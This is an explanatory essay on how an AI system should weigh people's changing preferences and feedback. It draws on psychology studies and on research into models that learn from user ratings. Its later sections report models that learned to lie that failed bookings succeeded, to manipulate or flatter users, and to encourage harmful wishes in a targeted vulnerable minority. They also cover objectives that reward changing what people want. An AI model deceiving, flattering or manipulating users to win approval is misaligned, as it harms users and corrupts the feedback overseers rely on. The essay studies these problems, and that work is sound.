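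*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies on lighter subjects, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they thought an AI couldn't change its mind. That reason may not apply to Ana, whose assistant changes the page whenever she asks.

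### New criteria or copied ones

The same doubt applies to people who grade an AI's work. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ask how much of the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues found comes from the particular outputs people happen to see. They compare such changes to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data.

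Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for an AI's answers, first after reading only the request and again after reading three answers to it. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. Their average number of criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

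Some of the new criteria clearly came from existing knowledge. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a rule against them. Others look more like copies of something in the answer. After an answer began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the client, a dietitian added that an answer should say "right away" whether a food is ideal. She may have recognised good practice or taken the rule from the answer.

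Szymanski and colleagues leave the question open, and their study couldn't have settled it, because everyone saw the same three answers to each request. A version of the first-draft test could settle it by showing groups of dietitians different answers to the same requests. If the groups wrote much the same new criteria, those criteria would probably be real refinements. If each group's criteria depended on the answers it had seen, many of them would be overfitting.

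### How to reduce steering

The best-supported precaution is to show Ana several distinct options. In the heating study, this lowered inflated ratings and drew out criticism of the weakest design. But the options have to differ in ways that matter. Three pages with photographs in different places would only help her decide where to put the photographs. The system should also wait before asking how much she likes the option she picks, because choosing an option can make her like it more.

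Less direct evidence supports varying the first draft from one customer to the next. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, groups that started from different numbers settled on very different prices, so a system that always opens with the same style of page could push all its customers the same way. Choosing the first draft at random would prevent the steering from always going in one direction, though each customer could still be steered. It would also let developers measure how much of the difference between first drafts remains in the finished pages. If much of it remains, they should be wary of treating approval of a finished page as evidence of what the customer wanted all along.

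The third precaution is to record what people say they want before showing them a draft. Szymanski and colleagues recommend this for experts, who often gave their most detailed professional criteria before seeing any answers. The researchers didn't test whether this leads to better grading. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine".

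However, people can still be influenced after they have stated an opinion. People in the second autocomplete experiment had given their opinions weeks earlier, and their opinions still shifted. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

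The statement makes the change visible. If Ana wrote on the first day that she had no view about photographs and now insists on them, the system can't tell from this whether the draft informed her or nudged her. But it has a good reason to show her a different page before it adds photographs of her staff to everything else.

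## Whether later reactions are better evidence than earlier ones

Suppose Ana's note from the first day, her reaction to the draft and her verdict after a month all disagree. Supporters of the third position would go by the verdict. That makes sense if people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a result and good at judging it afterwards. Psychologists have found errors in both the predictions and the judgments.

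### How well people predict their feelings

Affective forecasting means predicting how you will feel about something. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes an "impact bias", people's tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. One cause is that people think about the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives. When Ana imagines the new page, she pictures patients admiring the photographs, but not the broken printer and the staff rota that will take up most of the same day.

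Another cause is that people come to terms with events, especially bad ones, faster than they expect. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) describes an experiment in which people received unflattering feedback about their personalities. They were less upset when it came from a computer than from a clinician, presumably because a computer's opinion is easier to dismiss. But people who only predicted their reactions expected to be equally upset by both.

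Researchers have found that people overestimate how intensely they will react to many events, including exam grades, pregnancy tests and diets. *Time heals all wounds?* (2023) reports that people make the same error even after similar experiences that were less intense than they had predicted.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of this error comes from how researchers ask their questions. Before an election, a researcher might ask how happy you will be if your candidate loses, and you answer by thinking about the loss. Afterwards, the researcher asks how happy you are in general, when you may be thinking about something else. Levine's group found that people were accurate when both questions were about their feelings about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied by defending the impact bias. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) supports Levine's main point that people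 predict their feelings about an event better than their feelings in general. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) adds that some studies have found accurate forecasts and others have found underestimates.

A single figure for the size of the error would therefore be misleading. Ana may predict quite well how she will feel about the page, but much less well whether it will make her happier at work.

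Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reports that people are also usually right about whether they will feel good or bad. This helps Ana less when she expects to like two pages and has to choose between them. Suppose she predicts she would rate the page with photographs 9 out of 10 and the plain one 7. If her actual ratings would be 6 and 5, she has overestimated both but would still choose correctly, whereas if they would be 5 and 6, she would choose the wrong page. Studies of how people feel about a single event can't show which of these mistakes is more common.

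### What people remember

Psychologists distinguish experienced utility from remembered utility. Experienced utility is the sum of how good or bad each moment of an experience feels at the time, while remembered utility is how good or bad the experience seems in retrospect. When Ana gives her verdict after a month, she is reporting remembered utility.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, showed that people's later reactions can conflict with their earlier ones. Each of 32 students held one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for a minute. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for a minute, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Most found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students did the longer trial first.

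The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. Of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose it, while the other 11 split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

Seventeen of the original 32 correctly said that the longer trial had lasted longer, but people's beliefs about length had little to do with their choices. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They don't believe that students would have preferred to stay in the water if they had been offered a dry towel after the first minute.

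Their explanation is that people judge an unpleasant experience roughly by averaging its worst moment and its last one. In an earlier experiment, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series adds up to more discomfort, 19 instead of 15, but its worst and last ratings average 6, compared with 8 for the first.

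Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern in hospital patients in 1996. They recorded pain minute by minute for 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. Patients' later judgments of the total pain were closely related to the worst pain they reported and to the pain in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but Kahneman and colleagues report that the length of the procedure had no significant effect on patients' judgments, either straight afterwards or a month later.

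Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether a gentler ending would make patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant. They randomly assigned 682 patients to the usual procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain at the end averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the gentler ending and 2.5 without it. Afterwards, patients who had the gentler ending rated their total discomfort at 4.4, and the others rated theirs at 4.9.

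Over about five years, 53% of the patients who had the gentler ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, although it became statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories and test results.

Half a point out of ten is a small distortion. In the same trial, patients' average pain during the procedure predicted their memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than their worst pain (0.44) or their pain at the end (0.33). The length of the procedure hardly predicted their memories (0.10). So patients remembered fairly well how bad the procedure had typically felt, but gave little weight to how long it lasted.

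If Ana ignores how long a problem lasted, her judgment could easily mislead a system that learns from it. Suppose the plain page causes three confused phone calls a day for 20 working days, or 60 in total. The page with photographs causes none for 19 days and then 15 on the last day. If Ana judges each page by its worst and last days, she will prefer the plain one, although it caused four times as many calls.

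### Choices that people can't undo

Ana's verdict may also depend on whether she can still change the page. In their experiments, Gilbert and Ebert taught Harvard students to develop photographs and had each print two favourites. The students then had to give one print away. Some could swap it back over the next few days, and others could not.

The researchers followed 25 of these students, leaving out the only one who had asked to swap. Students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up, than students who could (a correlation of 0.45). A week later, when nobody could swap any longer, the difference was about the same but only marginally significant. A separate group of students predicted that being able to swap would make no difference.

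Students who knew their decision was final might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment in which people chose between two art posters and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange their pick. After 15 minutes, people who couldn't exchange it had moved their poster up by about 0.7 places in a ranking of nine. People who had a month to exchange it showed no such increase. When the researchers described this experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the less satisfied group, which could exchange the poster.

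Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of what they can't change. Someone who can't return a tiny sports car may come to enjoy how snug it is, while someone who can return it keeps wondering whether it is too small. The evidence is fairly thin, since the two experiments followed only 25 and 29 people and the results barely reached statistical significance. But if the effect is real, an assistant that ends every message by offering more changes may make Ana like her page less.

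It could also distort comparisons between assistants. If one allows revisions and another doesn't, the second may get better ratings for the same page. This isn't a good reason to refuse revisions. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to change your mind is valuable when you know little about an option in advance or when a mistake would be serious. A client who is still looking for flaws may also tell the system more about the page than one who has come to accept it.

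Asking people to explain a choice can affect their later satisfaction too. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home from a set of art prints and humorous posters. Some of the students first had to write down why they liked or disliked each one. These students chose the humorous posters more often than the others did, and they were less happy with their choice when the researchers phoned about three weeks later.

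Wilson's group thought that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter once a poster is on the wall. This supports giving more weight to later reactions, because the problem showed up only after people had lived with their posters. It also suggests that an assistant shouldn't make Ana justify every choice as she makes it.

### Getting used to the result

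Feelings about a change often fade as people get used to it, which psychologists call adaptation. Gilbert and Ebert trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought people sooner or later accommodate themselves to "whatever becomes their permanent situation".

In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people who had been left paralysed by accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, barely above the comparison group's 3.82. The paralysed people averaged 2.96, which was clearly lower than the other two groups but still above the middle of the scale. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so the study can't show how anyone's happiness had changed.

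Adaptation makes it harder to interpret a change in Ana's ratings. Suppose the page causes ten confused phone calls a day throughout its first three months, and her rating rises from 4 out of 10 in the first week to 7 at the end. The page hasn't become easier to use. She may mind the calls less, or she may have forgotten that a booking page could work without them. Pleasure can fade in the same way. Ana might rate the photographs 9 at first and 6 later because she has stopped noticing them. A system that compared an old page's rating after three months with a new page's rating in its first week would tend to favour new pages that people like at first sight.

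Whether a preference should count once someone has adapted to their circumstances is a separate question, which no rating can answer.

### Regret and continued belief among AI users

The largest body of evidence from AI use is Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude. They analyzed ratings of 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of these conversations, and to a higher share of those with the potential for harm.

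The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was substantially below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't really theirs, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

Such cases are rare. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found about 720 (0.048%) with signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018%) with signs that the user had acted against their values. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

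The researchers used regret as one of the signs that people had acted against their values, so someone who sent a message written by Claude and was delighted with the result would probably not have counted. The low approval ratings in this group are therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose it, and they don't show that people who act on bad advice usually come to regret it.

The group with false beliefs has the opposite problem, because one sign that a user had adopted a belief was a comment such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user would also write. The study also didn't ask anyone to rate the same advice before and after acting on it. In its summary of the research, Anthropic warns that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

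The individual cases still suggest why some people came to regret following Claude and others didn't. Those who sent messages Claude had written could see how the recipient responded. Those who believed in a conspiracy also suffered bad results, but many treated everything that happened as further proof of it.

### When to ask, what to compare and whom to ask

Later reactions correct mistakes well when people can see the results and still judge them by their original standard. The shoppers who tested RLHS, for example, learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Later reactions are much less reliable when the outcome has changed the person's standard, as it may for someone who has adapted to a bad page. The same is true when the outcome has kept the person from seeing the alternative, as it has for Ana, who has used only one page.

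How long the system should wait depends on what it is meant to learn. A few days may be enough to find out whether patients can see the next free appointment. To learn how much Ana cares about photographs, it should probably wait at least a week, since most of the inflated ratings in the job experiments by Simon and colleagues had faded by then. But waiting longer gives her more time to get used to the page's faults. The system could ask her after a week and again after three months, and count the phone calls throughout. If her rating rises while the number of calls stays the same, she may only have got used to the faults.

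Ana can't find out what a different page would have been like just by waiting. She would have to try one, perhaps by using each page for two weeks. If many clinics did this, half of them should start with the plain page, so that the order doesn't favour either design. But trying both isn't enough on its own, since most of the students in the cold-water experiment chose the option with more pain even after trying both. The system should also ask for a quick rating each day and add the ratings up, so that a month of small annoyances is fully counted.

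A second judge can help if the person's own standard has shifted. A new receptionist, or a patient booking for the first time, may notice faults that Ana no longer sees. Someone who has become convinced of a conspiracy will probably give the same answer if asked again later, so the second judge needs to be a friend or a doctor who doesn't share the belief.

But a second judge can make the same errors of memory. The doctors and nurses in the colonoscopy study judged each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings, and their judgments also followed the worst and final moments and ignored the procedure's length. Even the people who read a complete list of someone's discomfort ratings gave little weight to how long the discomfort had lasted. The clinic's phone records are probably better evidence of how much trouble Ana's page has caused over a month than anyone's overall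 impression.

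## What happens when a system can influence the reactions it learns from

So far, the errors in Ana's reactions have been accidents. Nobody gains when she forgets how long the phone calls went on or gets used to a bad page. But a system trained on her reactions scores higher when she reacts more favorably, and one way to get a more favorable reaction is to change what she wants.

In the earlier example, the page with photographs is worth 0.2 to Ana under her first-day preferences and 0.8 under her later ones. Suppose a plain page is worth 0.6 under the first set and 0.3 under the second. If her first-day preferences determine the score, the system does best by building the plain page, which scores 0.6. If her verdict after a month determines it, the system can score 0.8 by building the page with photographs and getting her to like it, perhaps by showing her only clinic pages with photographs.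 It could do this without lying to her, and she would be sincerely pleased with the result.

### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, a rule for how actions lead from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues added a parameter, θ, for everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge a step. The rule then gives the probability

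T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

which is the chance of reaching state sₜ₊₁ and preferences θₜ₊₁ when the system takes action aₜ in state sₜ and the person has preferences θₜ. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. For Ana, s is the current page, a is whatever the system shows or tells her next, and θ covers her tastes, her beliefs and even her mood. One step can now earn several different rewards, depending on which θ judges it, and the model leaves that choice open.

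People's preferences also change without any help from AI, so Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. They consider how likely θ would be to develop in each possible way if the system did nothing at every step. A plan influences the person if it changes those probabilities. A way of scoring the system creates an influence incentive if every plan that scores best influences the person. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect, and it doesn't imply that influence is bad, since a tutoring program that had no influence on its students would be useless.

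It isn't always obvious what doing nothing means. Researchers who study social media have compared recommender systems with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform. For Ana, doing nothing could mean keeping her old page or having no page.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind. He judges the two actions very differently depending on which state he is in.

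| Bob's state of mind | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step according to his state of mind at the time. He starts in his natural state, so he gives the first push -100. By the second push he is a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100, which cancels the first score. The third push makes the system's total positive.

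| Total after | Pushing every time | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 4 steps | 200 | 40 |

After n steps, pushing has earned 100n − 200 and doing nothing has earned 10n. A system that plans only two steps ahead will therefore leave Bob alone, but one that plans three or more steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would have hated the idea at the start.

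Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return from the second to the first. If the system can get more reward per step in the long run by changing the person's preferences than it ever could without changing them, then changing them is the best plan once the system looks far enough ahead.

Scoring each step this way can even favour something the person never wants. Suppose Ana gives a plain answer 5 points and a flattering one 0. Flattery puts her in a mood where she rates everything 20 points higher, so a plain answer gets 25 and a flattering one 20. Three plain answers earn 15 points. Two flattering answers followed by a plain one earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. She prefers plain answers in both moods, but the system does best by flattering her for as long as it can still profit from the mood. (The numbers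 come from Carroll and colleagues, who use them for an unnamed person and action.)

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in the preferences they use to evaluate the system's actions. In the table, R(t; θ) is the reward for step t under preferences θ. The interaction lasts n steps, so θ₀ is what the person wants at the start and θₙ is what they want at the end. Σ sums over all the steps.

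| Objective | What the system maximises | Appeal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The person living through each moment judges it | It can pay to change the person early and collect better ratings later |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θₙ) | People often judge better in retrospect | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | There seems to be no reason to change the person | It can lock people in, or push them away from θ₀ |
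| Natural-shifts reward | Σ of the average R(t; θ), using the preferences the person would probably have had at step t without the system | It allows for ordinary growth | It gives up on helping people grow in other ways, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only plans that leave the development of θ unchanged | It rules out influence | It often leaves little for the system to do |
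| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current step only | The system can't plan to profit from later changes | Some influence pays immediately, and short-sighted systems are less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ*), where θ* is the set of preferences that someone has judged correct | It works well if θ* is right | Someone has to choose θ*, and the system may still push the person away from it |
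| ParetoUD | A plan that no reachable θ rates below doing nothing, and that can't be improved for one θ without making it worse for another | No version of the person loses out | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward is the simplest form of the third position, since every step is judged by the preferences the person has at the end. It gives the worst result for Bob. If the system pushes him three times, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates every push 100, including the one he hated at the time, for a total of 300. Doing nothing earns 30. Pushing is the best plan even if there is only one step, because it earns 100 instead of 10.

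Existing systems don't fit these objectives exactly, because their designers usually assume preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward if we treat each word as a step, because raters judge an answer after reading the whole thing. If we treat each whole answer as a step, RLHF resembles myopic reward.

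A system may sometimes be right to use the judgment of someone it has changed. Carroll and colleagues give an example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudge while she is tired, but once she has more energy, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired again. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but any formula that uses only these numbers must give the same answer in both cases.

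### How the first position can trap someone or push them away

Initial reward, which keeps to the values someone has at the start, is a crude version of the first position. Privileged reward is a better version, in which θ* could be what a well-informed Ana would want. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as privileged reward, along with methods that correct for people's biases.

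If Bob starts in his natural state, initial reward protects him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best plan is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later recovers by chance and wants to be left alone, the system will do best by turning him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask to stay one. A system that learned on the first day that Ana likes photographs could lock in that preference by never showing her a good page without them.

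A system that serves someone's original preferences can also change those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. A system that serves his original ambition will therefore encourage him to write, and will keep encouraging him even after he comes to rate every step at −10. His unhappiness is an unavoidable side effect of fulfilling that ambition.

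Another of their examples is less plausible, as they admit, but shows the mechanism more clearly. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant that serves his original preference can succeed by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. The original Charlie would rate this outcome at 0, up from −1, but the anxious Charlie rates it at −5.

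Supporters of the first position could reply that these systems have the wrong θ. If Charlie's real values include not being anxious, a good description of them would have ruled out the plan. That is fair, but then θ must include what Charlie thinks about being changed as well as how much water he wants. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such wishes only indirectly, through the rewards for particular actions, and they suggest extending it so that people can judge changes to their own preferences.

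Final reward does no better with Derek. The best plan under this objective is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. He presumably then becomes an ambitious non-poet again and approves of all the poetry he hated writing.

### A rule that every version of the person can accept

Carroll and colleagues call a plan unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could reach. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a system to influence the person only through such plans.

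In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor took up, and in either one would consider staying stuck the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career. For Bob, the rule permits only inaction, because Bob in his natural state objects to every push. It also forbids the trainer from nudging Diana.

How much the rule permits can depend on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose Ana has no booking page, and both versions of her rate that at 0.1.

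| | First-day preferences | Possible later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Page with photographs | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both pages beat having no page under both sets of preferences, so the system may build either. But if she already has an old page that both her first-day self and her later self rate at 0.4, her later self would veto the plain page and her first-day self would veto the one with photographs. The system would have to keep the old page unless it could find a third design that both would accept.

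If the system could turn Ana into someone who hates all online booking, that future Ana would have a veto too, even if nobody intended to create her. The more easily a system can change people, the more versions of them it has to satisfy, so the rule may be least useful for the most persuasive systems. If the rule permits nothing, Carroll and colleagues think that is a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

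### Why hindsight can both help and hurt

Liang and colleagues found that judging an assistant in hindsight removes an incentive to mislead people. In Carroll and colleagues' model, however, a judgment at the end gives the system the most freedom to manipulate people. Both results can be right because they concern different things an assistant can change.

RLHS holds the customer's preferences fixed, and its simulator doesn't see the conversation, so a false claim earns no reward once the judge learns the truth. The final-reward objective lacks both protections. It evaluates outcomes by the customer's final θ, which Carroll and colleagues take to include beliefs unless someone models them separately. A customer who never discovers the lie therefore counts as satisfied.

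Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, but the chatbot persuades them that resolution hardly matters and that they should care about the colours. The customer buys a television without 8K, learns the truth about it and doesn't mind. They are judging the outcome with accurate information, but by a standard the chatbot has changed. RLHS wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the judge sees the conversation as well as the simulated outcome.

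So RLHS protects well against lies about results that someone can check. If Ana reports after a month that patients still can't find the next appointment, the assistant can't easily have talked her into believing it. But the assistant might have talked her into loving the photographs, if that is what she reports.

Liang and colleagues also ran a standard test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Lower scores mean less sycophancy. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685, ordinary RLHF on shopping conversations raised this to 0.700, and RLHS reduced it to 0.667. The changes are in the direction we would expect, but small.

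### Manipulation that models learned from feedback

Carroll also helped test the problem on trained models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to simulated users, who gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, then trained it on those ratings and repeated the process for several rounds.

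In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and liked answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. Training also increased problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

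Realistically, not every user would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2% of users vulnerable. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of the vulnerable users said or implied that they were gullible, which made them easier to pick out, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that clue.

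These experiments show that models can learn to win approval in ways that harm the user, even when they start out safe. They provide less evidence that models learn to change what people want. The users who wanted drugs did so already, and those with failed bookings came away with a false belief rather than a new desire. In the closest case, users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. But Williams and colleagues had set up the experiment so that those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic.

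No real people took part, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried training over up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce much more harm. So the most worrying prediction of Carroll and colleagues' model, that systems which plan further ahead will invest in changing people, remains largely untested in language models. Williams and colleagues do cite a study by Wen and others in which ordinary RLHF taught models to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

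### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

One of the changes to GPT-4o was an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT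 change over time.

The update's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company followed the users' judgement. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to catch this problem, because training had already rewarded the model for being liked. A test needs to measure something that the system hasn't learned to improve directly.

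Sharma and colleagues found unusually high approval for potentially harmful conversations with Claude, which fits this explanation. But a system can win approval this way without changing anyone's preferences. Eight weeks of covert argument achieved little in Velez and colleagues' experiment, so for now agreeing with people may raise a chatbot's ratings much more easily than changing their minds would.

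### What developers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to stop systems from planning far ahead. This would protect Bob, because influencing him only increases the system's reward at the third step, but it wouldn't prevent clickbait. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a misleading headline gets a better reaction now and leaves users disillusioned later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube tried planning further ahead partly to avoid this problem, but doing so could also reward a system for building user habits that take weeks to form.

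It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video service picks one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Each time it retrains on new data, it learns more about what its own later recommendations will do. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same choices as planning the whole session.

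Williams and colleagues tested two remedies during training. First, they mixed in standard safety data, which did little to reduce the harm even when it made up 75% of the training data. The added data improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. The tests often missed the harmful behaviour anyway, especially when the model directed it at only 2% of users.

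They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Steering is harder for a filter to catch because asking whether someone really wants to visit New York in bad weather can be helpful.

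Paid raters may be a safer source of feedback than users, since a model usually has no information about the individual rater and can't adapt to their weaknesses. But it can still learn tricks that work on most people. Making the system uncertain about what people want isn't enough to prevent manipulation either. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), which its authors summarise in *Learning and manipulating learning*, argues that an AI can manipulate even a learning process that starts with a range of possibilities and updates them on evidence. The paper also proposes conditions that a learning process could meet to avoid this.

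After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when users' ratings look good. This would have given the uneasy testers more weight in April 2025, but it depends on testers noticing the problem, and they would have trouble detecting a model that behaves badly with one user in fifty.

Objectives that forbid influence would go further, but they require estimating how people would have changed without the system. Carroll and others made such estimates for a recommender system in 2022, but they used simulated users and assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, which nobody knows in Ana's case.

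The developer could still keep the assistant from learning from opinions it talked Ana into. The number of confused phone calls is a good training signal because the assistant can't reduce it by praising the page to her. No similar measure can replace her opinion of the photographs, but the developer could ask for that opinion before the assistant has a chance to persuade her, and could keep it out of the assistant's reward until she has used a page that the assistant didn't choose.

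## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Suppose the developer solves every measurement problem. Ana's note from the first day accurately records that she wanted a plain page, and her verdict after a month accurately reflects that she loves the photographs. She had her facts right both times, and nobody tricked her. The system still has to build one page, and more data won't settle whether it should follow her earlier preference or her later one.

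Philosophers mostly study this problem through bigger decisions. Suppose Ana's brother Leo asks the same assistant to help him decide whether to adopt a child. He now prefers life without children, which leaves him time for friends and volunteering. But after watching friends become parents, he expects that if he adopted, he would love the child and wouldn't want his old life back. Does the preference he expects to have give him a reason to adopt?

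### Being glad afterwards

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and seeing a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, so she did. This reasoning seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl could use it to conclude that she should have a baby now, because she would love him and be glad she'd had him. Harman thinks the girl should wait, and asks what is wrong with her reasoning.

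Harman sets aside cases in which a drug or misleading evidence causes the gladness. The girl's later gladness would be reasonable, and she would understand her situation perfectly well. Her argument then has four steps:

1. If I do this, I will reasonably be glad I did it.
2. I won't know less at that point, or be a worse judge of what matters.
3. If I will reasonably prefer something later, from a position at least as good as my present one, I should prefer it now.
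4. So I should do it.

Harman rejects the third step. A similar rule for beliefs is plausible because beliefs should always match the truth, which doesn't change, so people can treat a better-informed future self as an expert. But what people can reasonably prefer can change, because they come to love particular people. A mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited to have a child, and still reasonably not wish for a life without her son. Before she conceives, she has no son to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason.

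A simpler objection is that the girl would be glad either way, since she would also love a child she had in her twenties. Harman agrees that this exposes a flaw, but thinks it misses part of the problem. When people expect to be glad whatever they do, they usually conclude that either choice is fine, but having a baby at fourteen isn't fine. Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman imagines a woman with four children who is barely managing. A fifth would leave the whole family worse off, but she would be far gladder of that child than of a prudent decision not to have one.

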